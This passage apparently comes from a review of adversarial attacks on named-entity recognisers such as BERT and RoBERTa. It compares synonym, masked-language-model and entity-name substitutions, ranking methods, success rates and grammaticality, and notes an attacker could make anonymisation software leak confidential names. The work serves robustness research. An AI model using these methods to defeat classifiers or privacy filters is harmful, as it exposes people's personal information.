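| Victim model | TextFooler | BAE, replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 36.3% | 30.8% |
| convolutional network | 40.8% | 29.7% |
| BERT | 38.3% | 45.0% |

BAE did better than TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons on the two older networks, but in only one of seven on BERT. Its advantage on the older networks could simply come from a handicap for TextFooler. Those networks used counter-fitted word vectors as input, the same kind that TextFooler uses to find synonyms. These vectors place synonyms close together, so a TextFooler substitution would hardly change the networks' input. Three of the datasets also had only 100 test texts each.

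Li, Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running CLARE against a BERT classifier with candidates from different models of the same size:

| Candidate source | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.4% | 8.3% | 95.2 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 79.3% | 6.3% | 88.9 | 0.75 |

On 1,000 texts, attacks with substitutes from BERT and RoBERTa had practically equal success rates, but the attack with BERT had to change more words. Li, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that attacking a model with its own information is less efficient. Every victim model was BERT, however, so RoBERTa may instead be a better source of substitutes against any victim.

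Lin and colleagues' results cover the other half of the test, with BERT as the source of substitutes and different victims. BERT-CRF lost 4.8 points and RoBERTa-CRF lost 5.2, so the victim built on the same model as the source was slightly harder to fool. Flair, which is based on a different language model, lost the least, 4.6 points. Selecting the sentences with BLSTM-CRF may have hidden a difference that a direct attack would reveal.

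A proper test would use both BERT and RoBERTa as sources of candidates and as victims, with the same search and constraints. If sharing a model matters, each model's candidates should do relatively worse against that same model. The existing results suggest at most a small disadvantage for a matched source and give no sign that a victim is much easier to fool with candidates from its own kind of model.

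## Replacing the entity name with another of the same type

An entity attack changes the name and keeps the context. It takes replacements from a list of names, so it avoids most of the grammatical errors that synonyms and language-model substitutes introduce. For example, almost any city can follow "the tournament in". Recognisers also make far more errors on new names than on new context words, which suggests that an entity attack can be both strong and natural, though how far this holds depends on how the attack picks the names.

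### Names from the same dataset

Dirkson and colleagues take the new names from the dataset. For each name that the victim model labelled correctly, the attack draws 50 random names of the same type and substitutes each into the sentence. It discards any sentence whose similarity to the original is below 0.8 and submits the rest to the victim. If several sentences fool the victim, the attack keeps the one most similar to the original.

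| | CoNLL-2003 | W-NUT 2017 | NCBI | BC5CDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names mislabelled | 97.5% | 89.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Of these, missed entirely | 21.3% | 71.4% | 100% | 86.1% |
| Median sentence similarity | 0.959 | 0.928 | 0.952 | 0.962 |

The context attack in the same study fully succeeded on only 20% to 42% of names. Two BERT models trained on scientific text did no better than ordinary BERT against the entity attack, mislabelling over 99% of names. Dirkson and colleagues conclude that BERT cannot label names correctly from context alone.

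The attack has up to 50 chances per name, however. If each random name fools the victim with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

With q at 7%, the chance that at least one of 50 replacements fools the victim is about 97%. A victim that labels 93% of random replacements correctly could therefore still mislabel at least one replacement for almost every name. The real average error rate must be higher than 7% if some sentences are harder to attack than others, or if the similarity filter leaves fewer than 50 candidates, but the study does not report it. The result shows that nearly every name has some replacement that the victim gets wrong, which is a weaker claim than saying the victim ignores context.

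On all four datasets except CoNLL-2003, the successful replacements were significantly rarer in the training and development data than the names they replaced. Dirkson and colleagues suggest that BERT's original training texts resemble CoNLL-2003 more closely than the other datasets, which would make rare names less of a problem. Alternatively, some attacks on CoNLL-2003 may succeed without unfamiliar names, since changing "New York" to "NEW YORK" was enough to make some of the victim models make errors.

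A list of organisations from CoNLL-2003 also contains city names that refer to sports teams. If "Chicago" from that list replaces "Wilson", the running example becomes "Chicago offered free rackets before the tournament in New York." Most readers would take Chicago to be the city, so a victim model that labels it as a location is arguably right. As with context words, the search will tend to select such cases. In 78.8% of the successful attacks on CoNLL-2003, the victim model assigned a wrong entity type, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

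The grammar ratings changed little. On the five-point scale, one CoNLL-2003 rater's average fell by 0.21 and the other's rose by 0.03, while the two BC5CDR raters' averages fell by 0.58 and 0.11. The study reports none of these differences as significant, but that is doubtful for the fall of 0.58, because the study marks a fall of 0.57 in the same rater's average under the context attack as significant. Each rater also saw only part of a sample of 100 sentences, so a moderate loss could have gone undetected.

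### Names from Wikidata

Lin and colleagues look for names outside the dataset. Their attack, RockNER, uses Wikidata, a free database of people, places and things, in three steps:

1. A program links each name in the text to its Wikidata entry, for example "Beijing" to the entry for the Chinese capital.
2. The entry's "instance of" field gives a fine-grained class, here "big city".
3. The database supplies other members of that class, such as "Bari" in Italy.

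They check the classes by hand and remove wrong links. For people, they randomly combine first, middle and last names from a Wikidata list. The attack then replaces every name in the test set with a random name of the same class. In the running example, "New York" might become "Bari", and "Wilson" might become the name of another sports equipment maker.

The replacement names are mostly absent from the recognisers' training data. In the original test set, 75.9% of the words in names of countries, cities and states also occur in the training data, compared with 17.3% after the attack. The replacement names are also unusually hard to recognise, because Lin and colleagues test each one as a sentence by itself and keep only those that the recognisers label wrongly.

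| Victim model | F1, original | F1, new names | F1, new names and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 40.1 |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 56.1 | 51.7 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 54.6 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 58.5 |

RoBERTa-CRF loses 29.0 points when the names are replaced and 5.2 when only the context words are. It loses 33.9 points when both are replaced, almost the sum of the two, and the same is roughly true of the other models. Lin and colleagues also compared the names that each attack caused the model to get wrong. Of all the names in either group, the share in both was only 0.04, and they conclude that the attacks target different weaknesses. But chance could produce a similar figure. If one attack caused new errors on 30% of names and the other independently caused them on 5%, the overlap would be about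 0.04.

They take the larger loss from new names as a sign that recognisers memorise names and make poor use of context. But the filter removes names that the models can recognise without context, so a model that correctly labels one of the remaining names in a sentence has probably used the context. RoBERTa-CRF still reaches an F1 of 63.4, which suggests that it uses context a good deal. This argument may not apply to people's names, because it is unclear whether they passed through the same filter.

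Part of the loss also comes from fine distinctions between labels. OntoNotes has one class for countries, cities and states and another for places such as mountains and rivers. Confusion between these two classes grew more than any other, by 30 percentage points. CoNLL-2003 puts both kinds of place in one class, so the same confusion would not count as an error there.

Lin and colleagues then tried to make RoBERTa-CRF more robust by adding altered sentences to its training data:

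| Added training examples | F1, original | F1, new names | F1, new names and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.4 | 63.4 | 58.5 |
| names with random letters | 92.6 | 66.3 | 60.0 |
| names from other sentences | 91.4 | 64.7 | 59.1 |
| halves of two sentences joined at a name | 92.0 | 61.1 | 56.5 |

The best method replaces each letter of a name with a random one and keeps the pattern of capitals, so "Wilson" might become "Qertap". It recovers 2.9 of the 29.0 points lost. The researchers suggest that nonsense names expose the model to more varied forms and force it to use the context. Real names from other sentences help less, perhaps because the model has already seen them.

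### A random swap is a different test

Both attacks favour names that the models get wrong. Dirkson and colleagues' attack tests each candidate name in the sentence on the victim model, while RockNER filters its list of names beforehand. Swapping names without this selection measures how well a model handles an average name from some population, and the results are very different.

Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, replaced every person in the CoNLL-2003 test set with a common name from one country, and repeated this with 20 names per country. The table gives BERT's F1 on persons, averaged over the 20 names:

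| Names | F1 |
|---|---|
| original | 98.2 |
| common US names | 99.1 |
| Russian | 98.9 |
| Indian | 98.6 |
| Indonesian | 92.0 |
| Vietnamese | 89.8 |

With common American names, BERT did better than on the original text. Precision hardly changed for any country, so the losses came almost entirely from missed names. Some individual names gave much worse results than the average. An older network without a pretrained language model had an F1 of 37.8 when every person was named "Trinity Washington", and 37.9 with the Vietnamese name "My On".

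When Agarwal and colleagues replaced people, places and organisations together, BERT's F1 over all types fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and to 88.2 with Vietnamese ones. RockNER lowered BERT-CRF's F1 by 31.4 points. The filter is only one possible reason for the gap. RockNER also uses a dataset with more entity types and scores whole names, whereas Agarwal and colleagues score single words without separating B from I labels, which is more lenient. Attacking the same model with a filtered and an unfiltered list of names would isolate the filter's effect.

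### Whether the entity attack escapes the trade-off

The entity attacks show that a stronger attack need not be less grammatical. Their advantage comes from replacing names. A verb has to agree with its subject and take the right objects, but a name in English usually only has to refer to the right kind of thing, so an attacker can choose among thousands of names without breaking the grammar.

The attack almost never preserves a sentence's meaning, as in the example that makes Tokyo the capital of China. The label is still correct, and the sentence can still seem natural because people do write false sentences. Incoherence makes a sentence less natural than falsehood does. Dirkson and colleagues found that their attack had replaced "U.S." with "Tavildara", a village in Tajikistan. A report on Tavildara's foreign policy would be grammatical, but few readers would take it for ordinary news.

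Narrower types reduce this problem. The biomedical attack replaced the anti-epileptic drug clonazepam with lorazepam, which the study also describes as anti-epileptic. Agarwal and colleagues divided organisations into groups such as banks, airlines and newspapers, because a sentence about withdrawing money from a bank would not make sense with the Mayo Clinic in the bank's place. They also replaced villages with villages and cities with cities, and used the new name consistently throughout a document. RockNER's Wikidata classes serve a similar purpose, but a shared class does not guarantee that the name fits. Beijing and Bari are both big cities, but Bari would not make sense in "Beijing rejected the American proposal", which refers to Beijing as a seat of government.

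*RockNER* reports no human ratings of the new sentences, and Dirkson and colleagues' raters judged only grammar. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the attack is strong and causes little loss of grammaticality, but it doesn't show whether readers would believe that a person wrote the text.

Requiring names to fit their sentences would also shrink the list of candidates. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes this limit in training data for a program that detects personal information. Replacing a quarter or half of the eligible organisation names with others matched only by type did not help the model. When the new name had to match its sentence and labels fully, only the original name qualified. As with synonyms, an attacker would have to choose how strictly to match names between these extremes.

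### Swapping names across types

In *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition Models Under Adversarial Attack*, Das and Paik (2022) replace the name of a person, place or organisation with a name of one of the other two types. They argue that this detects memorised names better than RockNER's swaps within a type. Four recognisers lost a large part of their F1 on five English datasets, and Flair did best on all five.

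Das and Paik attribute the losses to the models' tendency to label "London" as a place and "Alice" as a person whatever the context. This implies that the original label is still correct, which is often doubtful. If "Alice" replaces "Wilson" in the running example, the sentence becomes "Alice offered free rackets before the tournament in New York." "Alice" is now a person, so a recogniser that labels it as one is correct. If "Alice" replaces "New York", the context still calls for a place, but the sentence is strange. A cross-type swap therefore loses either the original label or the naturalness that a swap within a type is meant to preserve.

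A second attack moves names to random positions in the text, which usually destroys the grammar. Das and Paik consider failure the desirable result in this test, because a model that relies on context should perform poorly without it. All the models lost accuracy, but generally less than after the first attack, which Das and Paik take as further evidence that the models have learned the names themselves.

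### Two Polish recognisers

Earlier adversarial tests of NER all used English, according to *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs* (2023), and most replaced names. Walkowiak (2025), in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition models against adversarial attacks*, applied both of Dirkson and colleagues' attacks to Polish. One of the two models attacked, WiNER, is based on a Polish version of RoBERTa. The other, Liner2, is a conditional random field (CRF), an older kind of statistical model that chooses a sequence of labels from features such as spelling patterns, grammatical form and dictionary entries.

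The entity attack changes one name at a time and tries up to five replacements of the same class from other texts in the dataset. Walkowiak averages the results over the altered versions of a text, so the test is closer to a random swap than to a search for the most damaging name. The context attack replaces one word near a name with a neighbour from a vector space, also in five versions. Because both victim models return only labels, without scores, the attack ranks context words by hiding each one in turn and counting how many entities change.

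The test texts come from KPWr, a corpus of mixed genres, and CEN, a corpus of economic texts. The table shows F1:

| Dataset | Model | Original | Entity attack | Context attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPWr | Liner2 (CRF) | 86 | 76 | 84 |
| KPWr | WiNER (transformer) | 89 | 71 | 85 |
| CEN | Liner2 (CRF) | 88 | 76 | 86 |
| CEN | WiNER (transformer) | 92 | 75 | 91 |

The entity attack lowers scores by 10 to 18 points, and the context attack lowers them by 1 to 4. On both datasets, WiNER's score drops more than Liner2's under the entity attack and ends up slightly lower. Walkowiak concludes that Liner2, the CRF model, is more robust.

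These F1 scores include the labels of ordinary words, so replacing one name should lower them only a little, yet they fall by 17 or 18 points. One possible cause is misaligned labels, which can arise when the new name has more or fewer words than the old one. Single-word changes to the context would not misalign the labels. The study does not describe how it aligned them, so this is a conjecture.

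Walkowiak also reports the share of names that each model misses, finds only in part, or gives the wrong type. Adding the three gives the share of names with any error:

| Dataset | Model | Original | Entity attack | Context attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPWr | Liner2 (CRF) | 53% | 43% | 58% |
| KPWr | WiNER (transformer) | 29% | 37% | 34% |
| CEN | Liner2 (CRF) | 42% | 49% | 59% |
| CEN | WiNER (transformer) | 14% | 30% | 26% |

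The entity attack again harms WiNER more than Liner2, whose error rate on KPWr falls. But WiNER makes fewer errors than Liner2 in every column. Under the entity attack on KPWr, it misses 9% of names entirely, compared with 22% for Liner2. One of Walkowiak's concerns is that an attacker could make an anonymisation program leak confidential names, and WiNER is still the safer choice for such a program. Small differences mean little, because the spread between texts is about as large as the averages.

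The CRF's smaller loss also does not show that CRFs depend less on familiar names. In *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark for classical Sanskrit, a CRF and several fine-tuned language models had the largest performance gaps between names that occurred in training and names that did not.

Unlike English names, Polish names change their endings with their role in the sentence. "Warszawa" (Warsaw), for example, becomes "Warszawie" in "w Warszawie" ("in Warsaw"). In the Polish study, a name copied from another sentence may therefore have the wrong ending. Walkowiak describes no step that corrects this and reports no human ratings, so the finding that entity attacks leave grammar almost intact may not extend to Polish.

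### Real names that resemble something else

Recent work on large language models has only partly repeated these tests. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight such models, which reached an F1 of about 93 to 94 on CoNLL-2003 with the best output format. To test for memorisation, they replaced the label names with arbitrary symbols. The entity names stayed the same, so this test cannot measure how much the models rely on familiar names.

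Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, come closer to an entity attack. They collected more than 12,000 real names of people that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname "Adomite", for example, resembles the mineral name "adamite". They put each name into five short texts that would make sense for either a person or the other kind of thing. They chose the names by spelling alone, without querying the models.

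GPT-5 recognised 97% of popular first names as people, but only 72% of ambiguous names and 12% of the ambiguous names that resemble minerals. Flair, a conventional recogniser, found 83% of the ambiguous names. A survey of 204 volunteers concentrated on names the models often got wrong. The volunteers recognised 66% of the ambiguous names and 97% of the common ones. The label "person" is correct because people with these names exist, but a reader often cannot tell from the text that the name refers to a person.

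## Synonyms and masked-model substitutes compared on the same task

The attacks described so far differ in several parts at once, so their results don't show how much depends on the source of candidate words. Chen and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of two sources in NER. They attack the same victim model once with WordNet synonyms and once with words from a masked language model. Simoncini and Spanakis instead compare complete attacks under the same limits on time and queries.

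### The same words replaced from two sources

Chen and colleagues trained BERT on CoNLL-2003, OntoNotes and W-NUT 2017. Their attack keeps the names unchanged and uses one of five rules to choose which other words to replace. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each rule to the running example, "Wilson offered free rackets before the tournament in New York."

| Rule | Words it can choose | In the running example |
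|---|---|---|
| random | any word outside the names | offered, free, rackets, before, the, tournament, in |
| part of speech | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | offered, free, rackets, tournament |
| dependency parsing | words with a grammatical link to a name | offered, in |
| chunking | words in noun phrases close to a name | free, rackets, the, tournament |
| gradient | words that interact most with the names inside the model | all seven, ranked |

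The gradient rule uses Integrated Hessians, a method that estimates how strongly two input words act together on a model's output. If the victim relies on "rackets" to label "Wilson" as a company, the two words should interact strongly. This rule needs white-box access, while the other four don't use the victim at all.

For each chosen word, the attack either picks a random WordNet synonym or masks the word and uses RoBERTa to predict a replacement. It tries only one substitute per word from each source, so WordNet's small candidate sets are not the disadvantage they would be in a search.

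Replacing five words per sentence with synonyms lowered F1 by roughly 10% to 20%. Substitutes predicted by RoBERTa lowered it much further, although the resulting sentences were only slightly less similar to the originals than those with synonyms.

The attack's five changes replace more than a third of the average CoNLL-2003 test sentence, which has about 13 words, including punctuation. The search by Dirkson and colleagues needed only one change in over 75% of its successes. Many of the changes made by a fixed rule have no effect, so the loss of F1 reflects the typical effect of a source's substitutes rather than the largest effect they could have.

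On these figures, neither source is better on both similarity and attack strength. Because the gap in similarity is small and the gap in F1 is large, changing three words with RoBERTa could well leave a sentence as similar to the original as changing five with synonyms, and still lower F1 more. The masked model would then be the better source on both measures. But Chen and colleagues vary the number of changed words only for synonyms and compare the two sources only at five, so they don't test this.

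Some of the extra loss may also come from changed labels, as in the "guidance" case. This is more likely if RoBERTa fills all the gaps at once, because little in "Wilson ____ ____ ____ before the ____ in New York" suggests that Wilson is a company. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they fill the gaps one by one or whether they exclude predictions that introduce new names.

WordNet can also cause this problem. It lists "in" as an abbreviation of "inch", "indium" and "Indiana", so the random rule could put "Indiana" in front of "New York". But synonyms should cause fewer such cases than RoBERTa's words, so correcting the labels would probably narrow the gap between the sources, though it is unclear by how much.

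Both kinds of substitute did less damage on W-NUT. Chen and colleagues reason that its short, misspelt texts give the victim model little context to rely on, so changing the context matters less. But F1 on W-NUT is low even before the attack, so it has less room to fall. Dirkson and colleagues count only names that the victim model labelled correctly before the attack, and their synonym attack succeeded slightly more often on W-NUT than on CoNLL-2003, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation from context.

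### The strength of random word choice

Chen and colleagues aim to show that an attack should target informative words, and they conclude that their methods are more effective than strong baselines. Yet random choice and the gradient rule were the two most effective of the five rules for choosing words. Random choice is also the closest of the five to the earlier practice they criticise, picking words without regard to sentence structure. The part-of-speech rule was the weakest in most cases. It covers the same classes of word as the context attack by Lin and colleagues, so the claim holds if that is the baseline. Random choice lowered similarity more than the other rules did, so some of its strength came from making larger changes.

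The rules may not have had the same number of words to choose from. In the running example, only the random and gradient rules have five, and these were the two strongest rules. Chen and colleagues intend all rules to change the same number of words, but don't explain what happens when a rule runs out of words. Dependency parsing would run out first, which fits their observation that it was effective for small changes and gained little from larger ones.

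Function words may also matter more to a recogniser than the part-of-speech rule implies. For example, "in" before "New York" is a fairly good sign of a place. In *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues attack NER with substitutes from GPT-2. Changing "the China News program" to "my China News program" made the victim model label "China News" as a work of art instead of an organisation. They too found random choice nearly as effective as gradient-based choice, with an attack rate 5% lower on CoNLL-2003 and 10% lower on OntoNotes.

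### Similarity and how a sentence reads

Chen and colleagues take the higher similarity of synonyms as a sign that they preserve more of the meaning. This is a weak inference, because encoders barely distinguish synonyms from other words, and it is unclear which encoder the study used. The study has no evidence on how natural the sentences sound, since it includes no human ratings, perplexity scores or counts of grammar errors.

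The similarity score depends on the original sentence, but a reader sees only the new one. "Wilson offered free lessons" reads well, even though "lessons" is not close to "rackets". A synonym can be close in meaning and still read badly. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) uses a program that rewrites questions with WordNet. In one example, it turns "Who won the game?" into "Who prevailed the game?" The program takes synonyms only from the first sense WordNet lists, discards rare ones and matches the tense. "Prevailed" passes all these checks but cannot take an object. Chen and colleagues pick a synonym at random and describe no such checks, so their sentences could well be worse.

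A masked language model would rarely make this mistake, because it sees "the game" after the gap and looks for a verb that fits. One set of human ratings suggests that the difference is noticeable. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TextFlint*, present a toolkit for testing language models with altered text. For each kind of alteration, they asked three native speakers to rate 100 pairs of original and altered texts from 1 to 5. Plausibility in their study means that the text is reasonable and could come from a native speaker, which is close to naturalness. All three sources appear in their ratings for part-of-speech tagging, a sequence-labelling task like NER:

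| Source | Plausibility, original | Plausibility, altered | Grammar, original | Grammar, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 3.68 | 3.45 | 3.72 | 3.75 |
| word vectors | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.68 | 3.82 |
| masked language model | 3.71 | 3.70 | 3.68 | 3.63 |

Synonyms from WordNet and from word vectors both made the text less plausible, while the masked model's words made almost no difference. Grammar ratings hardly changed and were slightly higher for the synonyms. Raters therefore seem to have objected to the word choice rather than the syntax, as a reader might with a grammatical but odd phrase like "gratis racquets".

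The differences are small, though, and the ratings are noisy. In another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, adding typing errors raised average plausibility from 3.57 to 3.69. The masked model again did better than word vectors on that task, lowering plausibility by 0.05 points while word vectors lowered it by 0.33. In sentiment analysis of reviews, word vectors did better, raising the rating by 0.09 while the masked model lowered it by 0.09. Gui and colleagues rated WordNet synonyms for only one of these tasks. The ratings suggest that masked-model words read at least as naturally as synonyms, although the similarity scores might lead one to expect the opposite.

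### Six attacks in SeqAttack

Simoncini and Spanakis fine-tuned BERT on CoNLL-2003 for three epochs, then ran each of their adapted attacks on the same 256 test sentences.

Two of the attacks, BERT-Attack and CLARE, use masked language models. The tested version of BERT-Attack can change up to 40% of a sentence's words but cannot replace a number with a word, such as "4" with "car". The tested version of CLARE can replace and insert words but not merge them.

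DeepWordBug swaps two neighbouring letters, replaces one with a random letter, deletes one or inserts one, so "rackets" might become "rakcets". A limit on the Levenshtein distance, which counts single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions, keeps the text close to the original. Simoncini and Spanakis tested one version that can edit names and another that cannot, and ran the second with distance limits of 5 and 30. The last attack, SCPN, rewrites the whole sentence to fit one of a small set of grammatical patterns.

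| Attack | Attack rate | Words changed | Similarity | Added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 44% | 22% | 84% | 0.26 |
| CLARE | 37% | 70% | 86% | 0.33 |
| DeepWordBug, names protected, limit 5 | 27% | 18% | 86% | 1.60 |
| DeepWordBug, names protected, limit 30 | 30% | 21% | 83% | 3.05 |
| DeepWordBug, names editable, limit 5 | 78% | 24% | 77% | 1.40 |
| SCPN | 18% | 66% | 59% | 0.92 |

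All columns except the attack rate are averages over successful attacks, so each row describes a different set of sentences.

Among the 15 possible pairs of the six attacks, only one has an attack that beats the other on all four measures. BERT-Attack is stronger than SCPN, changes fewer words, keeps higher similarity and adds fewer errors. DeepWordBug with editable names succeeds far more often than BERT-Attack but does worse on the other three measures. BERT-Attack does better than CLARE on everything except similarity, where CLARE leads by two points. BERT-Attack's seven-point lead over CLARE in attack rate amounts to about 18 sentences, so chance may account for some of it.

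Several of these trade-offs depend on the share of words changed, and CLARE's 70% looks too high. Nine changes in a 13-word sentence would be surprising for an attack that stops at its first success. Simoncini and Spanakis define an insertion as one change, but one guess is that their program compared the two sentences position by position and so also counted every word after the insertion. Inserting "tennis" before "rackets" in the running example would then change 8 of 11 positions, or 73%. If the share of words changed were left out, CLARE would also beat SCPN and both name-protecting versions of DeepWordBug, although it only ties with one of them on similarity.

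Protecting the names reduced DeepWordBug's attack rate from 78% to 27%, and raising the edit limit from 5 to 30 increased it only to 30%. Being able to change names therefore matters much more than the number of edits. Entity attacks that replace whole names show the same pattern, but DeepWordBug's misspelled names are still easy for a reader to recognise, as in "Wislon" for "Wilson".

The error counts exaggerate the difference between letter-level and word-level attacks. LanguageTool's spelling checker should flag most scrambled words, but the tool misses many wrong verb forms, so BERT-Attack's 0.26 errors per sentence is probably an undercount. Simoncini and Spanakis's judgement that word-level examples are more fluent is still reasonable, but it is based on this count and on inspection of examples, without ratings from readers.

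### Counting names instead of sentences

BERT-Attack succeeds on more sentences than CLARE but damages fewer names. In its successful attacks the victim mislabelled only 20% of the names on average, against 56% for CLARE. Multiplying each figure by the attack rate gives a rough estimate of the share of all names lost:

| Attack | Attack rate × names mislabelled | Names still found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
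| BERT-Attack | 0.44 × 0.20 = 9% | 88% | 79 |
| CLARE | 0.37 × 0.56 = 21% | 81% | 79 |
| DeepWordBug, names editable | 0.78 × 0.64 = 50% | 49% | 49 |

The estimates agree fairly well with the reported recall in the next column. CLARE is about twice as damaging as BERT-Attack by this count, but equally damaging by F1.

F1 is equal because BERT-Attack lowers precision more, to 72% compared with 78% for CLARE. (The column is headed "Acc", but it must be precision, since it gives the reported F1.) For every 100 real names in the text, the victim labels about 122 names after BERT-Attack and 104 after CLARE. SeqAttack's goal function does not reward false names, so they are a side effect of the search. In some cases the victim has presumably mistaken an ordinary word for a name or split one name in two. In others BERT may have supplied a real name that the filter missed, like "Prince" in the earlier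 example, in which case the victim is right to label it.

### A later attack and CLARE's candidates

Jin and colleagues compare their attack with SeqAttack's published figures. Their attack masks the chosen words and takes the five best replacements from a version of GPT-2 trained to fill gaps. With at most two words changed per sentence, it succeeded on 45% of CoNLL-2003 sentences, changed 13% of the words and kept a similarity of 90%, all better than BERT-Attack. But it can also replace names with others of the same kind from Wikidata, which BERT-Attack cannot do, and DeepWordBug's results show how large an advantage changing names can be. Jin and colleagues report neither grammar errors nor human ratings.

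Their test on OntoNotes separates the two kinds of change. With up to three context words replaced and the names intact, BERT-CRF's F1 fell by 10.7 points, from 90.3 to 79.6. The context attack by Lin and colleagues, also limited to three words, lowered it by only 4.8 points. But the attacks also differ in their language model, in which of its suggestions they use and in how they choose the words to replace, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the source of the substitutes.

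Jin and colleagues also print ten of CLARE's unsuccessful attempts on a sentence that begins "Japan began the defence of their Asian Cup title". Each inserts something after "Japan", producing phrases such as "Japan an began" and "Japan ama began", and one inserts a control marker rather than a word. They conclude that CLARE's insertions cause syntax errors. The low error count in SeqAttack's results is compatible with this because it covers only successful attacks. TextAttack's low default threshold for CLARE may have allowed such unlikely candidates.

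CLARE's attempts are in alphabetical order, from "'s" to "ans". If the program tests them in this order, it could reach the limit of 512 queries before trying most of the vocabulary. Jin and colleagues estimate that CLARE usually generates more than 1,000 sentences per attack, and that its successes took about 33 queries on average. CLARE's attack rate of 37% may therefore depend more on the order of testing than on the quality of its candidates.

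### Training on the altered sentences

Simoncini and Spanakis also tested whether the altered sentences make a recogniser more robust. They trained a smaller model on 5,000 CoNLL-2003 sentences, about a third of the training data, and attacked it on those same sentences. They then added the resulting examples to the training data and trained again from scratch. Each retrained model faced the same attack that had produced its extra examples:

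| Attack | Added examples | F1 under attack | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | none | 89 | 20% |
| BERT-Attack | 500 | 94 | 16% |
| BERT-Attack | 1,000 | 94 | 12% |
| DeepWordBug, names editable | none | 51 | 89% |
| DeepWordBug, names editable | 500 | 72 | 84% |
| DeepWordBug, names editable | 1,000 | 77 | 82% |
| DeepWordBug, names editable | 2,000 | 79 | 82% |

Both kinds of example helped. F1 on ordinary text stayed at 90 with DeepWordBug's examples and rose to 91 with BERT-Attack's. BERT-Attack then succeeded two-fifths less often, while DeepWordBug succeeded nearly as often as before but lowered F1 much less.

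DeepWordBug's figures are hard to reconcile. With 2,000 added examples, the attack still succeeded on 82% of sentences and mislabelled 67% of the names in them, yet the model found 79% of all names. The goal function may explain this, because these tests used the ordinary version, which counts changes like the one in the "Caen" example as errors. The scoring library, seqeval, normally accepts such a name as correct if no name of the same type comes directly before it, so many of the remaining successes could be trivial changes of this kind.

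The time limit affects the results too. BERT-Attack succeeded on 44% of sentences against the full model, but on only 20% against the model trained on a third of the data, before any retraining. Having less training data is unlikely to make a model twice as robust. The attack had half as much time per sentence in the second test, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

They recommend word-level examples for training because such sentences are more likely to occur in real text. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. No model was tested against the other attack, so it is unknown whether examples from BERT-Attack protect against misspellings or synonyms. The experiment also lacked a comparison with 1,000 randomly altered examples, which would separate the benefit of training on successful attacks from the benefit of more varied data.

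### All three sources in one study

No published NER study appears to compare attacks that take their substitutes from WordNet, word vectors and a masked language model. Chen and colleagues leave out word vectors. Simoncini and Spanakis describe TextFooler, which uses word vectors, but do not test it. None of their attacks uses a dictionary. *Are Data Augmentation Methods in Named Entity Recognition Applicable for Uncertainty Estimation?* (2024) compares WordNet synonyms with a masked language model in NER, but as ways to enlarge the training data, and its masked model replaces names instead of context words. The toolkit by Gui and colleagues contains all three kinds of substitution, so the software for such a comparison exists.

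Results from separate studies are a poor substitute for a direct comparison, because the attacks were run under different conditions. BERT-Attack stops as soon as one name in a sentence is mislabelled, while the word-vector attack by Dirkson and colleagues targets every name, with no limit on queries but under a stricter similarity threshold. These differences make it unfair to compare their success rates on CoNLL-2003, whether BERT-Attack is scored by sentence or by name. The word-vector attack fully succeeded on 36.3% of names. BERT-Attack looks stronger by sentence, with a 44% success rate, but it caused only about 9% of names to be mislabelled, which makes the word-vector attack look four times as strong.

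## Choosing which words to replace, and how many

The choice of which words to replace can affect both an attack's strength and how similar the altered sentence is to the original, even when all substitutes come from the same source. In the running example, an attack that starts with "rackets" may need only one substitute to fool the victim model, while one that starts with "free" may change several words and still fail. Each extra change moves the sentence further from the original.

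### Ranking words by deletion

Dirkson and colleagues rank the context words by deleting each one in turn, as in the "paddles" example. Let X be the sentence, X₋w the sentence without the word w, and F the victim model's raw score for a label. For a name of one word with the correct label Y, the importance of w is

I = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X₋w), if the victim still chooses Y without w

I = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X₋w)] + [F_Z(X₋w) − F_Z(X)], if it now chooses a wrong label Z

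Suppose the target is "New York" and deleting "tournament" makes the victim mislabel "York" (the scores are invented):

| Word of the name | Score for the correct label | Score for the wrong label | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 7.0 → 6.2 | – | 0.8 |
| York | 6.5 → 3.0 | 1.0 → 3.4 | 3.5 + 2.4 = 5.9 |

Adding the two rows gives "tournament" an importance of 6.7. The formula gives much more importance to words whose deletion changes a label, even narrowly. If the correct score for "York" had stopped at 3.5, just above the wrong one, its row would have added 3.0 instead of 5.9.

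The formula comes from TextFooler. According to *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the ranking is meant to preserve the meaning by keeping the number of changes low. But the formula measures the effect of removing a word rather than replacing it. "Rackets" may rank first, yet replacing it has little effect if the only available substitute is "racquets".

In Dirkson and colleagues' successful attacks, the changed word was usually one or two positions from the name and was often a verb. Distant words mattered mainly in lists. Many words in a short sentence are close to a name, so the short distances may partly reflect sentence length.

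### What the ranking contributes

Dirkson and colleagues also ran their attack on CoNLL-2003 without the ranking:

| | With ranking | Without ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 37.3% | 9.5% |
| Partial success | 52.8% | 20.1% |
| Sentence similarity | 0.922 | 0.983 |
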